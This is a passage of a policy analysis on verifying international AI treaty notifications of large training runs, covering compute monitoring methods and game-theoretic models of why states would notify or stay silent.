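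Official records would be more accurate, and they require the consent of the supplier countries rather than the country that hosts the chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. Fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chip production, while more than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work unrelated to AI. They estimate that governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year. A system that verifies a chip's location by timing its responses to signals from known servers would take two to four years, and would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret digital key.

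Supporters of Plan A expect to trace 98.5% of chips but still worry about the rest. One participant in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of discovery. This is 50 times the 30,000 chips in the example above.

#### Secret sites

Spies, defectors and financial records may reveal a site that satellites miss. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are of little use for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than half the size of the largest known run,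 in 96 days.

The 10 MW limit is based on one open-source study. Its software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do much better. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' help, which suggests it considers their present methods insufficient.

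### Telling training from other work

Satellites can detect a missile launch but not a training run. They can show a data center's cooling fans turning, which indicates that its chips are working, but not what the chips are computing. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, let alone for what purpose, because rental agreements are secret. Intercepting communications doesn't help much either, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights over the site's internal network.

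Customer records can help detect an undeclared training run when a foreign developer rents its chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without a rule requiring providers to identify their customers. Like the American cloud proposal of 2024, such a rule would not need Beijing's consent, but it would miss Chinese-owned sites such as Horinger.

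*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what happens at large sites. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence rely on people. The other three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them almost at once. A frontier run involves many people, any of whom might report it. But a government can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk. Nobody can predict how often a programme would succeed. Parties to an agreement could promise to protect whistleblowers and to let inspectors interview engineers. A non-party has made no such promise, so its engineers would probably have to leave the country before they could speak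 safely.

Monitoring equipment could give firmer answers if the host allowed others to install it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that could be installed quickly in existing data centres and used between rival states. Network taps would record evidence of the chips' work, and a separate facility with no outside connection would examine random samples of it. According to the *System Overview*, this could distinguish training from answering users, or show that a site runs only approved models.

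A related proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of all the data that passed, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the code. The aim is to make it infeasible for an operator to send the results of an undisclosed run out through those cables.

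Members could also make large training runs impractical at sites meant only for serving customers. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers but not the updates that training requires. Inspectors would need to see the cables and make sure that nobody changed them, but they wouldn't need to read any code, which makes this one of the more attractive options for a rival that worries about industrial espionage.

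#### How ready the equipment is

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that sensors for chip activity would take one to three years to develop, and that secure devices for controlling what a chip can do would take two to five. They added that making enough sensors for millions of chips could take many more months, or even a couple of years. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the technology for monitoring Plan A's data centres was still one to two years away. The estimated wait has hardly shrunk, presumably because these estimates depend on governments funding a serious effort, which they haven't yet done.

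Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the equipment until researchers build and test it much more thoroughly. They also warn that monitoring can leak trade secrets and concentrate power. Both governments would have to examine each device, because a tap supplied by one side could also be used for spying.

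### Confirming the size of a declared run

When a state has declared a run, inspectors know where to look and can ask for records. Suppose a member announces a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a site with 30,000 chips that will last 96 days. At the speed assumed above, the run would use half of the chips' capacity over that period. The operator has to show what the chips did with the other half. It keeps a register of every job, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs, chosen at random, to check that the entries are true. Meters show whether the chips used more power than the registered jobs would need. If the jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time, too little time was left for a second large run.

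Computation that inspectors can't account for matters most at the biggest sites. Colossus 2 could perform almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 96 days. If inspectors could account for 99% of that, the other 1% would still be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the European threshold. At a site with 30,000 chips, the same 1% would allow a run of only 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty with a fixed threshold therefore needs much more exact checks in the United States, which has the largest sites, than in France.

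Repeating the jobs is the hardest step. Both governments would need to trust that the computers used for the test could not leak a developer's model or data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. A chip can also produce slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, so inspectors have to distinguish harmless variation from a false record.

Simple inspections could begin immediately if the host agreed. Inspectors would count the chips, match their serial numbers to a list and install cameras to confirm that nobody moves them. They could also compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw, though this becomes difficult where old and new chips share a building. Scher and Thiergart expect that setting up joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a site would take less than two years, with the START missile treaty as a precedent.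 If inspectors can't tell what some of the chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching those chips off and checking that they stay off.

Outsiders can check only the upper limit on a training run's size. With 81,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger could complete about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days. If China announced a run of 10²⁷ FLOP there in that time, satellite analysts would be right to doubt it. But they can't tell from images that a run was understated if its true size fits within the limit. A state that wants to hide its progress will understate its runs, so remote checks are weakest against the more likely kind of false declaration.

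### What works on a non-party

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules for hardware. The main methods for detecting an undeclared training run differ in the same way. The time estimates in the table come mostly from Scher and Thiergart (2024) and assume a serious effort.

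| Method | Whose consent it needs | Use on a non-party | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Yes | In use | Miss smaller sites and can't show what chips are doing |
| National intelligence | Nobody's | Yes | In use, with unknown success | Hard to show to other states |
| Chip sales records | Supplier countries' | Yes, for imported chips | Estimates exist; an official register could take under a year | Smuggled and home-made chips |
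| Electricity records | The host's utilities' | Rarely | Utilities already collect them | Other industries use similar amounts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The host's, for legal protection and access | Only people who leave or take great risks | Ready | Depends on loyalty and fear |
| Inspections and cameras | The host's | No | Immediately to two years | Intrusive |
| Sensors and network taps | The host's | No | One to five years | Not yet tested against a determined state |
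| Security features in chips | The chipmaker's, and usually the host's | Perhaps, in chips that it imports | One to five years | Older chips may need replacing |

Members can learn roughly how much computing power a non-party has at its large sites, and perhaps when a new site will open. They will rarely learn that a particular run has started unless an insider tells them. Within a member state, inspectors can already verify the hardware, and equipment may eventually let them verify the runs too. If a member refuses access, however, the others can learn no more about its runs than about a non-party's.

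The United States and China can both watch foreign sites without help. The United States has an extra advantage because American companies design most of the chips that other countries import, but this helps less in China as Huawei's production grows. China benefits from American openness, since permits for American sites are often online and the Memphis utility published a satellite picture marking the substations at Colossus and their capacities. Local authorities in China publish less, though Epoch used one of their announcements to estimate when Horinger's next building would open.

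Any government can buy images of a known site, and Epoch's work shows that a small private organisation can turn them into useful estimates. A treaty secretariat could do the same for members that have no satellites. Most members would still depend on American or Chinese intelligence to find a hidden site or to learn that a run had started in a state outside the treaty. Each of these two governments has reasons to exaggerate the other's activity and say little about its own, and neither would readily reveal the sources that could prove its claims.

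## How tiers and missing members change the incentive to notify

A state that could hide a training run has reason to announce it only if hiding it would leave the state worse off. The regimes described so far put states that hide runs at a disadvantage in very different ways, and some hardly do so at all.

| Regime | Form of notice | Legal force | Capable states outside | Means of checking | Consequence of silence |
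|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the 2024 draft rule (revoked) | Before a run | Binding on companies | All but the United States | Cluster reports and follow-up questions | Never tested |
| EU AI Act | Before or during a run | Binding on companies that supply the EU market | United States and China, though many of their developers must comply | Company documents and an expert panel | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the market |
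| US pre-release testing | Before a model's release | Voluntary | China | Government tests | Possible pressure, such as export controls |
| American state laws | Incident notification | Binding on companies | China, in practice | Audits in Illinois from 2028 | State penalties |
| Company pledges (Seoul, Hiroshima, White House) | Safety reports, with none on individual runs | Promise | China, apart from a few companies | Anyone can look for a missing report | Bad publicity |
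| US–China channel | Incident notification | Political promise | Neither frontier state | None agreed | None agreed |
| US–Russian missile agreement, 1988 | Before a launch | Treaty duty | China | Satellites | The other side may mistake a test for an attack |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Before a launch | Political promise | China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel | Members' own satellites and annual totals | Criticism |
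| India–Pakistan missile agreement, 2005 | Before a launch | Treaty duty | China | Each side's own surveillance | Complaints |
| Russia–China missile agreement, 2009 | Before a launch | Treaty duty | United States, India | Early-warning systems | The other side may mistake a test for an attack |
| Nuclear safeguards | Declarations of material and planned plants | Treaty duty, but voluntary for five weapon states | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Inspectors | Possible report to the Security Council |
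| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Incident notification | Treaty duty, but voluntary for weapons accidents | None of the five weapon states | Radiation monitors abroad | Exposure and blame |
| Espoo Convention, 1991 | Notice with consultation | Treaty duty | United States, Russia, China | Visible building work and a compliance committee | A finding of breach, often years later |
| Customary law | Notice with consultation | Binding on all states | None | Courts, if both states accept them | Usually a declaration of breach |

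In the regimes with the best records, a state that gives notice gets something it wants in return, and formal penalties are not the main incentive. Under the 1988 missile agreement, the state's rival won't misread its tests, and under nuclear safeguards, inspectors check its neighbours' plants.

Legal force is a poor guide to which notification regimes last. The Hague Code is not legally binding, but it continued for more than seven years without a single American notice. The Espoo Convention is binding, yet Britain waited more than four years after approving Hinkley Point C before it invited Germany's comments. The reactor was as easy to detect as any missile, so detection alone doesn't ensure timely consultation either.

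### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a state is about to start a run above the compute threshold. If it notifies, it gains *b*, the value of reassuring other states and of the notices they send in return. It loses *c*, the cost of revealing its position, and *r*, any penalty that others impose on states that notify. If it stays silent, the others detect the run with probability *q* and impose a penalty *p*. Silence therefore has an expected cost of *qp*, and the state does better to notify if

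*b* − *c* − *r* + *qp* > 0.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let *b* be 2 and *c* be 3, so that the state loses slightly more by notifying than it gains. The penalty depends on the state's tier. It is 10 for breaking a treaty, 2 for breaking a political promise, and 0 for a non-party, which has broken neither.

| Status | *p* | Detection needed if *r* = 0 | Detection needed if *r* = 1 |
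|---|---|---|---|
| Binding tier | 10 | *q* above 0.1 | *q* above 0.2 |
| Voluntary tier | 2 | *q* above 0.5 | The state never notifies |
| Non-party | 0 | The state never notifies | The state never notifies |

A small penalty for notifying doubles the detection rate that the binding tier needs and stops all notification in the voluntary tier. Members could try to make up for weak detection with harsher penalties. If they would detect only one undeclared run in 20, the treaty penalty would have to exceed 20 instead of 10, or 40 if notifying also brought a penalty of 1.

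When some states stay outside, those that joined have less incentive to notify. Suppose 1.5 of the 2 units of benefit come from a rival's notices. If the rival doesn't join, the benefit *b* falls to 0.5, and the detection probability needed in the binding tier rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

A non-party may still notify if it gains more than it loses, as China did before its 2024 missile test. Other states would have seen the missile anyway, so the notice gave little away. The model can include this effect by setting *c*, the loss from revealing a run, to 3(1 − *q*), so that it shrinks as detection improves. With *r* at zero, a non-party then notifies once *q* exceeds one third, so better detection can influence states that nobody can punish. For training runs, however, outsiders probably detect far fewer than one in three.

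#### The leader, the follower and everyone else

The terms also vary with a state's capability.

| State | *b* | *c* | *r* | *p* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | *q* above 0.5 |
| Follower | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | *q* above 0.4 |
| State without large runs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | None |

The leading state learns little from other states' notifications and is hard to punish for withholding its own. A follower gains more from being warned of the leader's runs, but its own notifications reveal what chips it has and risk tighter export controls. A state without large runs reports that it has nothing to declare.

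On these figures, the United States and China may need different remedies. If the deal included checks that reassured Washington about hidden Chinese programmes, the leader's benefit might rise from 1 to 2.5, and the detection needed would fall from 0.5 to about 0.13. If Beijing believed that its notices would not lead to new chip restrictions, the follower's *r* would fall to zero, and the detection needed would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

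The model does not account for false notices. A state that declares a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the true figure is 10²⁷ may get most of the benefit of notifying with a fraction of the drawbacks. Other states would have to verify the size of the run, which is harder than learning that it exists.

### When honest states pay a penalty

Public health provides a clear example of *r*. The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, and it is likely to bring travel or trade restrictions, as WHO's *Reporting events* explains. The prospect of restrictions therefore counts toward the legal duty to report an outbreak, but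 it also gives the government an economic reason to hide it.

The 24 hours start when the government has assessed the event, which may be some time after the outbreak begins. India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment, according to a WHO compilation (2023). The article as published by the Council of the EU contains no such limit. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if its deadline started only once a government had decided whether a run was notifiable.

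Outbreaks are hard to conceal for long. WHO may use sources other than official notices. In an average month, it scans about 60,000 pieces of information and identifies some 35 new events (WHO, 2023). States reported nearly 5,000 events between 2007 and 2022, while WHO declared only seven international emergencies. Most notices are therefore routine, which probably makes them easier to send.

In November 2021, South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and several countries quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. In *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), the foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill at detecting variants and complained that countries elsewhere had met a very different reaction when they found new variants. WHO officials warned that such bans could deter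 governments from reporting future variants, according to The Washington Times (2021).

The governments that closed their borders may have been trying only to protect their own people, but the next government to find a variant would still expect to lose tourists and trade. The regulations are already intended to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but they did not prevent the bans.

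An AI agreement could forbid members from using a notice as grounds for chip controls, but a government could easily cite another reason. Leaving the number and type of chips out of the notice would be safer, because the recipient would have less to act on.

#### The American rejection of the 2024 amendments

In 2024 WHO's members amended the regulations and added a category of "pandemic emergency" for the gravest threats, according to New India Abroad (2025). On 18 July 2025 the United States formally rejected the amendments, which would have bound it despite its withdrawal from WHO. The US health department (HHS) and the State Department said in a joint statement that the amendments would give WHO undue influence over American health policy. Italy also rejected them, 9colonne reports.

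The amended text now applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO, but not to the United States. The regulations therefore have two tiers, and a state enters the stricter one unless it objects in time. An AI treaty could use the same default to raise its standards without waiting for every member to ratify each change. It would still need a frontier state's active support, because other members cannot provide that state's notices.

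In its statement, the United States objected to an international body's authority and did not single out the duty to report outbreaks. It might therefore accept notices sent directly between governments more readily than a secretariat with its own powers.

### Broad membership or demanding duties

Punishing members for hiding runs does little if they can leave the treaty. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that a treaty must deter states from staying outside as well as from breaking its rules. The most serious breach is to behave exactly like a non-party. If members can make a credible threat that is large enough to keep a state from leaving, smaller threats will prevent smaller breaches.

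Punishment usually hurts the states that carry it out, so large threats are often hard to believe. Barrett's main example of a credible threat is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade with non-parties, and members had their own reason to impose the restrictions because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties implied that they would restrict its trade, and this worked.

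Few developers would move abroad to avoid sending a short notice, so chip-exporting members would gain little by cutting off a non-party, and they would lose sales. The threat of chip sanctions would be more credible under the ambitious treaties that rely on it, such as a ban on large runs, because a ban would push training into other countries.

Barrett argues that two states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can sustain full cooperation if each threatens to stop when the other does. With three or more states, that may be impossible, because they can renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat. This favours starting with the United States and China alone. If China stopped sending notices and the United States could tell, the United States could stop too and lose almost nothing.

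#### What good compliance proves

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) warns against reading too much into the high rate at which states keep their treaties. It compares such states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. Governments may comply because they chose duties they would mostly have carried out anyway. The paper calls a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

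Deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%. Even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. By this standard, missile launch notices are fairly shallow, since a government often wants its rival to know that a launch is only a test. Notice of a secret training run would be a much deeper duty and need stronger enforcement.

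Downs and colleagues are answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who think that most breaches come from vague rules, limited capacity or unexpected change. On that view, clear procedures and practical help work better than punishment. This is plausible for a small ministry that has never estimated the FLOP of a training run, but less so for a government that deliberately hides one.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left terms such as "naval base" undefined, and Japan understated the size of its ships. The cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, even though warships are much easier to measure than training runs, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about.

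#### Different duties in one agreement

If a treaty lets members adopt different levels of a policy, a reluctant state can join without weakening the duties of the rest. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off scholars often assume between many members and demanding duties depends on requiring the same policy from every member. Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would face this trade-off, and VoxEU finds that climate negotiators have repeatedly proved him right.

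The best theoretical argument for tiers is that a lighter duty can bring in a reluctant state without any loss to the other members. Kenya, for example, could send a one-line annual statement while China gave advance notice of each large run. But the argument doesn't help if the reluctant state is the United States, because a lighter duty would add it to the treaty while leaving out most of the information the treaty was meant to provide.

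*Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* examines more than 200 global environmental treaties and finds that specific obligations reduce participation but that monitoring and enforcement do not. An AI treaty might therefore lose fewer members if it kept its inspections but asked states to report only a FLOP range and a month for each training run. However, data centres are more sensitive than most subjects of environmental treaties, so inspections could deter more states from an AI treaty.

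Short agreements might also attract members. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a model in which loose, short-lived agreements with many members leave every country better off than tight, lasting ones with few. The benefit in that model builds up over time, as it does with climate protection. Training notices lose much of their value once the models are public, so the result is only weak support for a loose AI agreement.

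### Whether a voluntary tier helps the binding one

International lawyers often call binding agreements "hard law" and political promises "soft law". Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat the difference as a matter of degree. An agreement is harder if it creates legal duties, states them precisely, and lets a third party interpret them. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise three ways in which Abbott and Snidal think cooperation can grow: a general framework can gain detail, a small group can gain members, and a political promise can become law.

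States could take any of three routes to notification of AI training runs. They could sign a framework treaty now and agree on a compute threshold later. The United States and China could exchange notices first and then admit other states. Or governments could send notices voluntarily until the practice was familiar enough to make compulsory. This last route may never produce a duty, since China's missile notices show no sign of becoming one.

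Shaffer and Pollack argue that hard and soft law support each other mainly when powerful states agree. When those states disagree, each tends to promote rules in the organisation that suits it best. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The United States relied on the World Trade Organization's binding rules, while the EU could cite an environmental protocol that the United States had not joined.

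The conflict affected both kinds of law. Delegates to the body that sets voluntary food standards feared that the WTO would use the body's texts against them, so they turned from technical discussion to bargaining. The WTO's panel ruled mostly on procedure and avoided deciding whether the products were safe. In a later article on security, Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found that governments and other groups had used soft-law statements on humanitarian intervention to weaken older rules on the use of force.

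The same could happen with notices of training runs. A technical group might agree on how to count FLOP, but not if its members thought the answer would later decide which of their companies had a legal duty to notify. China could promote one voluntary form through its organisation in Shanghai while the United States promoted another through its allies. Each could then say it was already being transparent and did not need a treaty. A binding agreement should therefore state that a voluntary notice sent elsewhere does not fulfil the legal duty.

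The United States and Russia avoided this conflict in their missile agreements because they agreed on the purpose of launch notices. The United States has no launch-notice agreement with China, which also has not joined the Hague Code.

#### Why capable states may choose the lighter tier

States often leave out the courts and monitoring that would make their promises more credible. According to Shaffer and Pollack's summary of Guzman's work, this can be rational because a state that is unsure whether it will keep a promise wants to lose less of its reputation if it breaks it. A frontier state has good reason to be unsure, since it can't know what its companies or military will want to train in three years, or how secret that work will need to be.

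Suppose the chance of detection is 0.3 and, as in the model's first set of numbers, notifiers face no penalty. A member of the binding tier notifies and loses 1 unit on each run, because it would lose 3 by staying silent. A member of the voluntary tier stays silent and loses 0.6 on average. If both tiers offer the same benefits, such as chips or expert help, a capable state is better off joining the voluntary tier and sending no notices.

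The binding tier must therefore offer an extra benefit worth more than 0.4 units a run in this example. Its members could receive one another's full notices, while voluntary members saw only an annual summary. Binding members could also have the only votes on changes to the compute threshold. The United States would probably care most about access to inspectors' findings on Chinese sites, while China would care more about early warning of American models.

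Members could instead close the voluntary tier to any state with a large cluster, just as the nuclear agency denies its lightest rules to any state with a nuclear facility. A frontier state would then have to choose between accepting binding duties and staying out. This would protect the binding tier from defections, but the regime could lose a voluntary member that would have sent some notices.

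### What others infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence can reveal information if others interpret it sceptically. A seller with a good product has reason to prove its quality, so buyers suspect the products of sellers who prove nothing. Sellers of fairly good products then want to prove their quality too, to escape that suspicion, and so on down to the worst.

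For example, four states might have largest runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with each wanting its rivals to think its run is small. If all are silent, rivals assume the average, 2.5 × 10²⁶. The states with runs of 1 and 2 therefore gain by proving their true size. The average for the remaining two is now 3.5, so the state with a run of 3 also discloses. Three states have then notified voluntarily, and rivals can conclude that the silent state has the largest run.

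This result holds only if disclosure does a state no harm and others can confirm what it discloses, conditions that training runs rarely meet. Suppose disclosing harms a state as much as having rivals overestimate its run by 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all four states start out silent, the one with a run of 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP still discloses. The other three runs average 3 × 10²⁶, so the state with a run of 2 × 10²⁶ would correct an overestimate of only 1 × 10²⁶ by disclosing. This is less than the harm, so it stays silent, as do the two states with larger runs.

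To interpret a government's silence, rivals must also know which news it would consider bad. A government may hide a very large run because it is alarming, or a small one because it is embarrassing. China worries that openness exposes its small nuclear arsenal, and it could have the same worry about its chips. Leading AI companies have stopped publishing details of their training, and their customers have not treated this as a sign of weakness.

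The meaning of silence depends on the tier. A binding member that sends no notice by the deadline has implicitly declared that it has no run above the threshold. A voluntary member may have no run, or may have chosen not to announce one. Suppose a voluntary member has a large run under way half the time. If it announces four runs out of five, a rival that hears nothing can put the chance of a run at about 17%. If it announces only one in five, the chance is still about 44%, close to the 50% the rival would have assumed without any notification system. A rival learns almost nothing from a non-party's silence, because nobody expected a notice.

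A fixed reporting date would make silence easier to interpret. Members of a voluntary tier could be asked for a statement every quarter, even when they had nothing to announce, much as the American draft rule of 2024 would have required of companies. A government with a secret run would then have to lie in writing or visibly miss the date, and a state that had always replied on time would struggle to explain a missing statement.
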